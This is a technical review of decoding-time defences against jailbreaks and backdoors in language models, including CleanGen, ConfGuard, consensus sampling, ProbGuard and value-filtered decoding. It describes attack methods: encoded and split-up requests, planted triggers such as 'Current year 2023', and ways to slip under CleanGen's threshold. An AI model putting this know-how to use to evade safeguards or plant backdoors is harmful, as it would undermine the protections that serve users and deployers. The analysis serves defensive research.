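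$$c = \sigma(n - n' - b)$$

where $b$ is an adjustable constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $b = 0$, counts of 12 and 4 give a coefficient above 0.999, and equal counts give 0.5. The idea is that a jailbreak sets the model's aims of being helpful and being harmless against each other, and that this conflict affects the number of plausible next tokens.

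An unusual number of candidate tokens is a very indirect sign of harm, since a request for a baby's name would also have many plausible next tokens. Gu and colleagues, testing a rival method, found that Alignment-Enhanced Decoding kept the success rate of most attacks on Vicuna below 10% but nearly halved the quality of ordinary answers, from 4.03 to 2.06 out of 5. It also took five to seven times as long per token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the DeepInception attack succeeded more often with the defence (98%) than without it (84%).

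### Subtracting bad behaviour

*DExperts* introduced the anti-expert in 2021 as a way to steer text away from toxic language. It trains an expert on non-toxic text and an anti-expert on toxic text, then shifts the main model's log-probabilities by the difference between them:

$$\log \tilde p(x) = \log p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(\log p^{+}(x) - \log p^{-}(x)\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the expert, $p^{-}$ is the anti-expert, and the constant makes the new probabilities sum to one. SecDecoding uses the same formula, with the small model before fine-tuning as $p^{-}$.

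ROSE (2024) gets both kinds of behaviour from a single model. It runs the model once with ordinary instructions and once with a reverse prompt, which tells it to behave badly, and penalises the tokens that the reverse prompt makes more likely. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (2024) optimises a pair of prompts, one to bring out safe behaviour and the other unsafe behaviour. Neither method changes the model's weights.

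Using logarithms changes which differences in probability matter. In the invented example below, the model can begin only with "Sure" or "I". The model under its ordinary prompt serves as both $p$ and $p^{+}$, and the model under a reverse prompt serves as $p^{-}$. The linear column uses a formula like SafeDecoding's, $p + \alpha(p^{+} - p^{-})$. Both rules use $\alpha = 3$.

| Token | Ordinary prompt | Reverse prompt | Linear rule | Logarithmic rule |
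|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.993 |

The linear rule still ranks "Sure" above "I" because the two probabilities of "I" differ by only 0.09. The logarithmic rule uses their ratio. "I" is ten times as probable under the ordinary prompt, and cubing that ratio multiplies the weight of "I" by 1,000.

This sensitivity makes it easier to select an unlikely refusal, but it can also make nonsense more likely. Suppose a third token, a stray bracket, had probability 0.001 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00001 under the reverse prompt. Its ratio would be 100, so its weight would grow a millionfold, to ten times that of "I". A defender can prevent this by first discarding tokens that are unlikely under the ordinary prompt, but this might discard refusals too.

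### What generic misbehaviour reveals

An anti-expert represents bad behaviour in general, whereas an attacker wants something in particular. Suppose the anti-expert were perfect, so that it wrote exactly as the model would write if its response were certain to be bad in this general sense. Let $g(s)$ be the probability of such a response after the prefix $s$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(x \mid s)}{p^{-}(x \mid s)} = \frac{g(s)}{g(s, x)}$$

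so penalising the anti-expert lowers the probability of tokens that make generic misbehaviour more likely. The corresponding factor in the exact correction is $(1 - h(s, x))/(1 - h(s))$, where $h$ concerns the attacker's actual goal.

Even if $g$ and $h$ were equal, the two formulas would have their strongest effects on different tokens. If two nearly harmless tokens lead to harm 1% and 0.1% of the time, the exact correction treats them almost alike, while the anti-expert formula favours the safer one by a factor of 10 with $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 with $\alpha = 3$. If two dangerous tokens have harm probabilities of 95% and 50%, the exact correction favours the safer one by a factor of 10, and the anti-expert formula with $\alpha = 1$ by only 1.9. The anti-expert formula is therefore likely to reduce quality somewhat on harmless requests, even with a perfect anti-expert.

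When $g$ and $h$ differ, the penalty can help the attacker. The publisher's assistant, for example, must not reveal the endings of detective novels. If the reverse prompt is an instruction to be rude, the penalty will make insults less probable but do nothing to prevent spoilers. An instruction to deceive users could make spoilers more likely, because the anti-expert would name the wrong murderer and penalising its choices would raise the probability of the right one.

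A better reverse prompt would tell the assistant to answer every request. The anti-expert receives the same prompt from the attacker as the main model, so if the prompt asks for a spoiler, a fully obedient anti-expert will start to give one, and the tokens it makes more likely will be the ones the defender wants to penalise. Because the attacker's prompt supplies the goal, the defender does not have to name it in advance. This works only if the ordinary model is less likely than the anti-expert to answer harmful requests and equally likely to answer harmless ones. A well-designed anti-expert therefore measures how likely a model is to comply, which is very close to what SafeDecoding measures with its refusals.

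### When both models miss the attack

All of these comparisons fail if the two models give every token the same probability ($p^{+} = p^{-}$). The difference is then zero for every token, so both the linear and the logarithmic rule return the original probabilities, however large $\alpha$ is. The attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence.

ROSE seems especially vulnerable to this because it uses the same weights to compute both sets of probabilities. A jailbreak that overrides a model's safety instructions may produce the same compliant answer under either prompt. An expert fine-tuned from the base model is also similar to it, so a prompt that jailbreaks one has a fair chance of jailbreaking the other.

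A partial blind spot is less serious, because a method can amplify a small difference between the two small models. But SecDecoding protects harmless answers by lowering its strength $\alpha$ when the difference is small, so a weak warning has little effect. Suppose a jailbreak leaves the small expert with a probability of 0.02 for "I", while the small base model and the large model each give "I" 0.01, and "Sure" has the rest. With $\alpha$ fixed at 10, the logarithmic rule would raise "I" to 92%. If "I" is the only refusal token that counts, the difference $d_t$ is 0.01 and SecDecoding reduces $\alpha$ to 0.95, which leaves "I" at about 2%.

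Small experts add another weakness, because a large model may understand a request in a cipher or a rare language that a small model can't. The small base model and the small expert will then both treat the request as meaningless text, while the large model answers it. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence depends on whether the small models recognise harmful intent. Their results fit this concern but don't prove it. With small experts of the same size, attacks succeeded 3% of the time on the uncensored Llama-3-8B and 12% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

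Fang and colleagues give an example of an encoded request that got past SafeThinker on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt used base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, to ask for a program to break into a government database. It also banned words such as "cannot" and "however". The model laughed theatrically, as instructed, and then described painting a nude portrait. Fang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the attacker got nothing useful, presumably because the model couldn't decode the request properly. A model that could decode it but still failed to recognise the danger would be a bigger problem.

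Fang and colleagues also conclude that GCG and DeepInception rarely make the two models diverge, because changing the similarity threshold did not affect the attacks' success rates. This would be worrying if true, but the experiment can't establish it. With the handover switched off, GCG's success rate was already zero and DeepInception's was 0.8%, so the handover could hardly lower either.

An attacker who splits a goal into harmless questions also gets past both models, because no single answer contains anything a refusal expert would reject.

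Using helpers from a different family of models can make some attacks succeed less often and others more often. When Wang, Liu and colleagues guided the uncensored Qwen2-72B with small Llama-3 models instead of small Qwen2 models, DeepInception's success rate fell from 28% to 0%, but that of the SAP attack prompts rose from 3% to 14%. The average over all seven attacks fell from about 8% to 5%. On Qwen2-7B, the same change raised the average from 1% to 3%. Using the Llama-3 helpers also required converting between vocabularies. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that models that usually refuse in different words can occasionally work against each other, lowering the probability of both refusals.

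## What if the attacker has altered the model itself?

The defences in the last two sections assume that the attacker can only write a prompt. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the model by planting a trigger and the response they want in its training data. The trigger might be a rare word or the phrase "Current year 2023", and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in a prompt.

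People who download a model rarely see its training data, so they know neither the trigger nor the planted content. The prompt may not reveal the attack either. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers with a rare word from backdoors that ordinary users trigger with a common one, such as a politician's name. In the second case, the user is the victim and the request is innocent.

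### Why refusals don't help much

Li and colleagues, who developed the CleanGen defence, describe a model that an attacker had trained to mention McDonald's. Its answer to "What is a polygon?" listed triangles, pentagons and hexagons, then added that polygons appear in everyday objects such as the McDonald's logo.

A refusal expert is unlikely to catch this. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't make a restaurant's name less probable, and SafeDecoding would have switched back to the base model long before the name came up. If the defender makes the expert by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model, the copy probably has the backdoor too, in which case comparing the two models wouldn't reveal it. Refusing to define a polygon would also be a failure.

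The same applies to a slanted opinion of a politician or an extra line in a computer program. Refusals matter only when the planted content is something a safe model would refuse to write, such as instructions for a robbery.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, trained Llama-2-7B (2023) and Qwen1.5-4B (2024) to write "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". The backdoor worked almost every time. After further fine-tuning on clean examples, it still worked at least 94.9% of the time, and after preference training, at least 99.8%. The backdoor probably survived because the new examples didn't contain the trigger, so training on them did little to change how the models responded to it.

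### Removing content the defender has already seen

Li, Chen and colleagues' method, SANDE, retrains the model to ignore the trigger. This is simple if the defender knows the trigger. The defender adds it to ordinary prompts, pairs those prompts with good answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

Usually the defender doesn't know the trigger, so SANDE learns a substitute called a parrot prompt. This is a list of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the input. Write $c$ for the parrot prompt, $x$ for an ordinary prompt, $y$ for a good answer to it and $r$ for the planted response. The first stage keeps the model $\theta$ fixed and searches for the $c$ that best brings out the planted response. The second stage keeps $c$ fixed and trains the model to give the good answer anyway:

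$$\max_{c} \sum_{x} \log p_\theta(r \mid c, x) \qquad \text{then} \qquad \max_{\theta} \sum_{(x, y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

In the main tests, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.34% or less, even when the defender knew only the first token of the planted response. It also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 0.2 to 2.8 points when the defender knew the whole planted response and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when the defender knew only the first token.

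Li, Chen and colleagues present the first-token version as a solution for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the response, but someone still has to notice the planted text before using SANDE. They argue that noticing it is easy because the attacker's intent should be obvious. That is plausible for "You are stupid" but less so for a restaurant's name at the end of a geometry lesson. SANDE also assumes that the planted text comes at the start of the response, which is not the case in the polygon example.

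The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SANDE requires full access to the model's weights but no clean second model. CleanGen does need a second model, but it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted content.

### Checking each token against a second model

CleanGen uses the fact that a backdoored model gives planted tokens a very high probability, while a model without the backdoor usually doesn't. The defender runs the suspect model, called the target, alongside a reference model that has the same vocabulary but can be less capable.

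The target drafts the next $k$ tokens, with $k = 4$ by default. The reference model then reads the whole draft in one pass and computes the probability it would have given each token. For a drafted token $x$ after the prefix $s$, the suspicion score is

$$\frac{p(x \mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)}$$

where $p$ is the target's probability and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. If a token's score reaches 20, CleanGen discards that token and the rest of the draft. The reference model chooses a replacement, and the target carries on from there.

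Suppose the target model gives "McDonald" a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.03, the score is 30 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the reference model gives it 0.10, perhaps because the user asked about fast food, the score is 9 and CleanGen keeps the word.

Dividing by the reference probability also keeps the score close to one for tokens that are probable for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as "Christie" after "Agatha", because both models give them a high probability.

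The test has a built-in limit. The target's probability can't exceed one, so the score can't exceed $1/p_{\text{ref}}$, and it can reach 20 only if

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s) \leq \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

CleanGen can therefore never flag a token to which the reference model gives more than 5%, however certain the target is.

This matters most for planted content made of ordinary words. A slanted sentence might have ten tokens, each with probability 0.9 in the target and 0.3 in the reference model. Every token would score 3, so CleanGen would keep them all. Yet the target would be $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as likely as the reference model to write the whole sentence. Anchored Decoding prevents this build-up with a total allowance, which CleanGen lacks.

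### How CleanGen performed

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five backdoors that other researchers had designed, in 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama and Llama 2 (both 2023). The table shows results without and with the defence.

| Planted content | Model | Attack success | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of McDonald's | Alpaca-2-7B | 20% → 0% | 6.10 → 6.09 |
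| Negative statements about Joe Biden | Alpaca-7B | 35% → 2% | 5.08 → 5.11 |
| A line of code that prints "pwned!" | Alpaca-7B | 45% → 0% | 5.02 → 5.14 |
| Harmful answers in the second turn of a chat | Vicuna-7B | 65% → 2% | 6.31 → 6.30 |
| Harmful answers in a single turn | Alpaca-2-7B | 77% → 3% | 5.81 → 5.77 |

The alternatives tested either left some backdoors working or damaged the model. Fine-tuning on clean data eliminated the McDonald's backdoor but left the two-turn one working 76% of the time. Removing many of the model's weights and then fine-tuning it cut every attack's success rate to 12% or less, but MT-Bench scores fell to between 3.8 and 4.7. Speculative decoding with the same two models barely helped against most attacks, which makes sense because it is designed to reproduce the target model's own output faster.

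Evaluators can score some backdoors more reliably than jailbreaks because they know exactly what the attacker planted. Li and colleagues could search the responses for "McDonald" or the planted line of code. For the opinion test, which was cruder, GPT-3.5 rated each response's attitude to Biden from −5 to +5, and only scores below zero counted as successes for the attacker. A backdoor that turned strongly positive answers into slightly positive ones would have scored 0%.

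At every threshold from 5 to 50, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. With a threshold of 50, CleanGen can replace only tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 2% or less, so most of the planted content must have contained tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about planted content that an unaltered model might plausibly produce. The attacks also predate CleanGen, so nobody had designed them to stay below its threshold.

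On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. These replacements were unnecessary, but the MT-Bench scores suggest most were harmless, presumably because the reference model's tokens also fitted the sentence.

The defence made generation 1.30 times as slow on average, and the draft length $k$ explains much of this figure. Suppose each token has the same independent chance $q$ of replacement. A round then produces $(1 - (1-q)^k)/q$ tokens on average, and it takes $k$ passes through the target and one through the reference model. If all passes take equally long, the time per token, relative to the target alone, is

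$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1 - (1-q)^k}$$

A short draft requires a reference pass for almost every token, while a long one wastes work whenever CleanGen discards its end. With $q = 0.089$, the value Li and colleagues measured, the formula gives 2.0 for $k = 1$, 1.43 for $k = 4$ and 2.2 for $k = 20$. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93.

### What the reference model has to be free of

A provably clean reference model is hard to find, so Li and colleagues allow the reference model to contain a backdoor, provided that a different attacker planted it.

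They tested this by using models with one backdoor as references for models with another. In four of the six combinations, the attack never succeeded. In the other two it succeeded 4% and 5% of the time, and MT-Bench scores stayed between 5.3 and 6.0. This is expected, because a prompt with the target's trigger usually doesn't contain the reference model's trigger, so the reference model behaves as if it were clean.

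The experiments left out pairs of models with the same backdoor, because CleanGen can't work on them. If both models give the planted token a probability of 0.9, the score is 1. The attacker could also get past the 5% limit with a weaker compromise of the reference model, by raising its probability for each planted token from 0.1% to 6%.

Independence is also hard to establish. Li and colleagues built their reference models from Llama and Llama 2, and the backdoored models were fine-tuned versions of the same two families. The experiments therefore cover attackers who tampered with the fine-tuning data. An attacker who planted text in the web pages used for pretraining could have put the same backdoor in both models. Requiring a shared vocabulary makes independence even harder to establish, because models with the same vocabulary often come from the same developer.

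In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that CleanGen reduced the success of three further backdoors to zero. They limit this conclusion to defenders who have access to token probabilities and a trusted reference model suited to the same task.

The choice of reference model can also affect honest answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) by raising an alarm if CleanGen changed the meaning of a response too much. The detector caught 71% to 94% of triggered responses, depending on the dataset. But it raised false alarms on 54% of clean prompts in one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 2% in ordinary chats. They attribute the false alarms to differences in how the reference model and Llama handle clean text. The multiple-choice format may have contributed, because replacing one token in a response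 like "The answer is B" can change the whole answer. The detector took 2.42 times as long as the undefended model, though CleanGen wasn't designed for this use and Wang, Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival.

### Detecting a backdoor with one model

That competing defence, ConfGuard, does not use a reference model. It stops the response if the target model gives its top choice a probability above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row.

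The idea is that planted text repeats far more often in training than anything else. If an attacker puts the same response in 10% of 10,000 examples, and training goes through the data three times, the model sees that response 3,000 times and each clean example only three times. The model memorises the planted text so thoroughly that it gives each next word a very high probability, whereas normal writing has regular points where several words would fit.

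Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (both 2024). It detected an average of 94% to 99.8% of triggered responses, depending on the model and dataset, with average false alarm rates of 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest rate was for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, which the researchers suspect the model had already seen in training. ConfGuard added less than 1% to the response time.

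However, ConfGuard's main tests used fixed planted strings, such as a command that downloads a malicious program. A brand name is too short to fill the ten-token window on its own. A slanted opinion can be worded differently every time, so no single sentence would repeat often enough for the model to memorise it. ConfGuard therefore avoids the need for an independent model by assuming that the planted content is long and always the same.

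### Trusting a majority instead of one model

Consensus sampling also compares models, but the defender doesn't need to know which ones are clean. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models and assumes only that some number of them are safe. With three models, at least two of them safe, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write a complete response.
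2. Compute the probability of that response under all three models.
3. Accept the response with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the two lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all three probabilities}}$$

4. If the response fails, try again, up to $R$ times in total. If every attempt fails, give no answer.

Suppose one model has a backdoor and writes a planted response with probability 0.3, while the other two each write it with probability 0.000001. The acceptance probability is then about 1 in 100,000. For an ordinary response that the three models write with probabilities 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, the acceptance probability is 90%.

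Because it compares complete responses, the method catches differences that build up over many tokens, which CleanGen's test can miss. It also comes with a guarantee. For any goal set $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\Pr(\text{output} \in \mathcal{H}) \leq R \times \bar h$$

where $\bar h$ is the average probability that the two safest models produce something in $\mathcal{H}$. The defender doesn't need to know $\mathcal{H}$, and the inequality holds whatever the third model does. If each safe model would produce the attacker's content once in a million responses and $R$ is 10, the system does so at most once in 100,000.

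Kalai and colleagues expect the method to be more useful against backdoors than jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models to defeat it, but a single jailbreak prompt often works on many models.

The drawback is that the system may rarely answer. If each attempt passes with probability $Z$, the system gives no answer after $R$ attempts with probability $(1 - Z)^R$. Two honest language models can phrase the same long answer very differently, so each may assign the other's wording a tiny probability, and $Z$ can shrink exponentially with the length of the response. If $Z$ is 0.001 and $R$ is 10, the system gives no answer 99% of the time. Answering at least half the time would take $R = 693$, which makes the guarantee 69 times as weak as with $R = 10$.

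Kalai and colleagues' main practical test avoided this problem. They compared two ordinary copies of an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B (2025), with a version that hid credit card numbers in its pictures. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with $R = 4$ it always gave an answer. But the two ordinary copies were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, which independently developed language models would not. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the method suits short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, better than long free text.

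*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also criticises the frequent refusals, and reports that security drops sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task. Kalai and colleagues' inequality already allows for hostile models, so such an adversary can push the real risk closer to the inequality's limit but not past it.

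## Can a defence predict where a response is heading?

Comparing two models can show that a token is unusual, but not whether the response will have a harmful ending. The exact correction from Bayes' rule requires the probability of a harmful ending after each candidate token. Several defences now use a predictor trained to estimate that probability from the unfinished response.

### A judge in place of the attacker

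Nobody can train such a predictor on $\mathcal{H}$ itself, because the defender doesn't know what is in it. These defences rely on a judge instead, usually another language model, which reads a finished response and labels it safe or unsafe. Let $J(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the response $y$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. The value function is the probability that the response will end up safe, given the prefix $s$:

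$$V(s) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - J(y)\bigr)$$

This is $1 - h(s)$ with the judge's standard of harm in place of the attacker's goal. The sum covers everything the undefended model might write, so $V$ describes where the response would go if the defence did not intervene from here on.

The substitution makes the problem learnable, since a defender can have a judge label as many responses as the budget allows. But the defence then depends on the judge's definition of a safe response, which is the same for every prompt, whereas the goal set that Xu and colleagues describe depends on what one attacker wants. An ordinary safety judge would label "The gardener did it" safe, so a response about to spoil a detective novel would have a value close to one. The publisher could instruct the judge to forbid spoilers, which is easier than listing every possible spoiler.

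A judge can also forbid content that no attacker was seeking. Einbinder and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore the author's intentions and to label a response unsafe if it contains a slur, even as an example of offensive language. If a teacher asked which words to block on a class forum, the judge would therefore label an answer that listed slurs as unsafe.

Judge models often disagree about whether a response is safe. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, compared several judges with the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and responses. GPT-5 agreed with the labels 79% of the time and marked as unsafe 41% of the responses that the dataset labels safe. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had similar results. CalibEval, a small judge that Huang and colleagues trained, agreed 94% of the time. They take this as evidence that CalibEval is more accurate, but it may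 only have learned the dataset's definition of harm, while the three larger models applied a stricter one.

### Learning from sampled endings

ProbGuard predicts the probability of an unsafe ending, $1 - V(s)$, from the prompt and the first few tokens of the response. Huang and colleagues produced its training data.

1. A model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a response to a harmful request.
2. The model continues from that prefix 16 separate times, for up to 512 tokens each.
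3. CalibEval labels the 16 responses, and the share it labels unsafe becomes the target. If 12 are unsafe, the target is 0.75.
4. ProbGuard learns to output the target.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. When Huang and colleagues compared these targets with estimates from 128 samples, 3.6% of prefixes switched between safe and unsafe.

Training can average out much of this error. With target $C$ and prediction $\hat C$, the loss is

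$$-\bigl[\,C \log \hat C + (1 - C)\log(1 - \hat C)\,\bigr]$$

If the targets for similar prefixes scatter around the true probability, predicting that probability gives the lowest average loss. A predictor trained on many similar prefixes can therefore be more accurate than any one of its targets.

At each step, ProbGuard takes the 50 most probable tokens, looks up a vector for each, and averages the vectors in proportion to the probabilities, rather than reading the response's tokens directly. Two responses that both begin with "Sure" therefore produce different averages if "I" had a 15% chance in one and almost none in the other. Because the method needs only probabilities, one predictor can work with models that have different architectures and vocabularies. Huang and colleagues used it with Qwen3-8B (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT (both 2024).

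The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the sampled share. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, ProbGuard scored 0.014, a typical error of about 0.12. Noise in the 16-sample targets accounts for roughly a third of that score. The next-best method, Qwen3Guard-stream, scored 0.115, a typical error of 0.34. It is a version of the Qwen team's safety classifier that scores a response while the model is writing it.

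Most of the predictor's advantage probably comes from training on sampled endings, which none of the rival classifiers had done. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra information in the probabilities, but when they trained the predictor on the tokens alone, its Brier score rose only from 0.014 to 0.016, still about seven times better than Qwen3Guard-stream's. They also tested the rival classifiers on forecasting, although those classifiers had been trained to label text.

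The next test used jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B. The table shows average success rates over six attacks when each defence could stop the response after ten tokens. HarmBench, like AdvBench, is a collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's safety classifier.

| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
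| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |

These rates are low for ten tokens of evidence, and the scoring was reasonably independent because CalibEval supplied the training labels and GPT-5 judged the results. But Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on harmful requests and report no false alarm rate on harmless ones. A defence that stopped every response would score 0% in both columns. Without results on ordinary conversations, we can't tell whether ProbGuard separates attacks from honest questions or stops anything that doesn't begin like a refusal.

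Attackers can also use value functions. *Jailbreak Value Decoding*, the method in *Probing the Safety Response Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), uses one to steer a model towards unsafe continuations.

### Tilting the probabilities or cutting them off

Stopping a response is the bluntest use of a forecast. A defender can also estimate the value after each candidate token, $V(s, x)$, and adjust the token probabilities. The exact correction multiplies each probability by this value and rescales. Several earlier methods, including Controlled Decoding (2023), aim for an exponential version known as the Gibbs policy:

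$$p_G(x \mid s) \propto p_\theta(x \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V(s, x)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula comes from trading off a high average value against a small KL divergence from the original probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Einbinder and colleagues replace the exponential with a hard threshold $c$. Their method, value-filtered decoding, gives zero probability to every token whose value is below $c$ and rescales the rest:

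$$p_c(x \mid s) = \frac{p_\theta(x \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(s, x) \geq c\}}{\sum_{x'} p_\theta(x' \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(s, x') \geq c\}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Of all the distributions that exclude the low-value tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

The invented jailbreak from the exact correction shows how the rules differ.

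| Token | Original | Value | Exact correction | Gibbs, λ = 2 | Gibbs, λ = 10 | Threshold, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

With $\lambda = 2$, "Sure" remains almost as likely as "I". Values lie between zero and one, so the Gibbs policy can't raise one token's probability relative to another's by more than a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, which is 7.4 here, even if the second token is certain to lead to harm. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 solves this but interferes with harmless answers. Given two tokens with values of 0.99 and 0.95, it raises the first token's probability relative to the second's by 49%, while the threshold doesn't change their relative probabilities. In this example, however, the threshold raises the probability of "Here"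 to 0.25, although that token leads to harm 70% of the time.

With the true value function, a filter with any threshold $c$ above zero would make every finished response safe by the judge's standard. A complete response has a value of 1 if the judge classifies it as safe and 0 otherwise, so the filter would never allow the last token of an unsafe response. It also couldn't run out of acceptable tokens partway through, because $V(s)$ is the average of the values after each possible next token, and at least one of those values must be at least as high as the average. The threshold would only control how early the filter steps in. With $c$ near zero, it would behave like a mask that waits until harm is almost certain.

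Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering by the true value never lowers the expected safety of a response and keeps it at or above $c$. In practice they have to estimate the value, using a small network that takes the model's hidden state as input. They trained this network on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 responses to each prompt.

1. Draw one token from the model's ordinary probabilities.
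2. If its estimated value is at least $c$, keep it.
3. Otherwise draw 39 more and keep the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, keep the one with the highest estimated value.

The fallback in step 4 could matter a lot against a strong jailbreak. If the acceptable tokens have a combined probability of 1%, all 40 draws will miss them 67% of the time, and the method will then output the least bad of the bad tokens. On the datasets Einbinder and colleagues used, whose prompts were not jailbreaks, fewer than 10% of responses needed the fallback, except at the strictest setting on one dataset, where 68% did.

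### A limit on false interventions

Value-filtered decoding comes with a guarantee about false interventions, meaning changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of answering a given prompt safely. As the response grows, define

$$S = \frac{1 - V(s)}{V(s)} \times \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

By Bayes' rule, $S$ is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. It equals 1 before the model has written anything. Among safe responses, its expected value after the next token always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

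A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20. This is Ville's inequality. The value drops below $c$ exactly when $S$ rises above $\frac{1-c}{c} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$, so for a safe response

$$\Pr(\text{value ever falls below } c) \leq \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $c = 0.05$, the bound is 0.6% if $p = 0.9$ and 21% if $p = 0.2$. If a jailbreak has reduced $p$ to 0.01, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, but false interventions are not the defender's main concern in that case.

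For a population of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average $(1-p)/p$ over the safe responses. Prompts with a high $p$ supply more of those responses, so the average simplifies to $(1 - \bar p)/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the overall share of safe responses. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which 84% of the model's responses were harmless, a defender who wanted to disturb no more than 5% of safe responses could set $c$ at about 0.21. With the true value function, that setting would also remove every unsafe response.

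The inequality holds for the true value but may not hold for an estimate, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by experiment. They collect responses the judge labelled safe and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. With 860 such responses and a 5% limit on false interventions, the rule picks the highest threshold that leaves no more than 42 of them below it. This works even if the estimates are poor, provided that future safe responses resemble the collected ones. A defender who calibrated on cookery questions and then opened the service to nurses could not rely on the limit. In their tests, the actual rate of false interventions stayed close to the chosen limit.

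The guarantee also does not cover missed attacks. An estimator that gave every token a value of 1 would never intervene, so it would satisfy any limit and stop no harm.

### How much safety the filter bought

Einbinder and colleagues experimented with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (both 2024) and Gemma-4-E4B (2026). The figures below are probably for Mistral, which produced their sample responses. BeaverTails is another dataset of safety-related prompts.

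| Limit on false interventions | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Responses unchanged, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 12.8% |

The rise from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF is a real improvement, but it required a setting that lets the filter alter up to 45% of safe responses. With that limit at 5%, which most developers would presumably prefer, the filter made no measurable difference.

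The last column suggests why. At the 5% limit, the filter changed about 17% of responses. Safe responses can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must also have changed most of the unsafe responses, nearly all of which stayed unsafe. The filter seems to have detected unsafe responses more easily than it corrected them. With a low threshold, the filter accepts replacement tokens that are only slightly better than the ones it rejects, and the base model then continues in much the same direction.

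Better estimates later in the response would fix this, since the true value of an unsafe response has to reach zero by the end. But the learned estimates didn't improve. With a cut-off of 0.5, they identified about 70% of unsafe HH-RLHF responses from the first quarter of the response and 69% from the last quarter.

Changing a word can also make a response worse. When asked about petrol bombs, Mistral without the filter declined and suggested reading about the history of the term. With the filter, its answer diverged from the unfiltered one partway through a sentence and described what a petrol bomb is made of. Einbinder and colleagues published this example and two similar ones alongside their successes.

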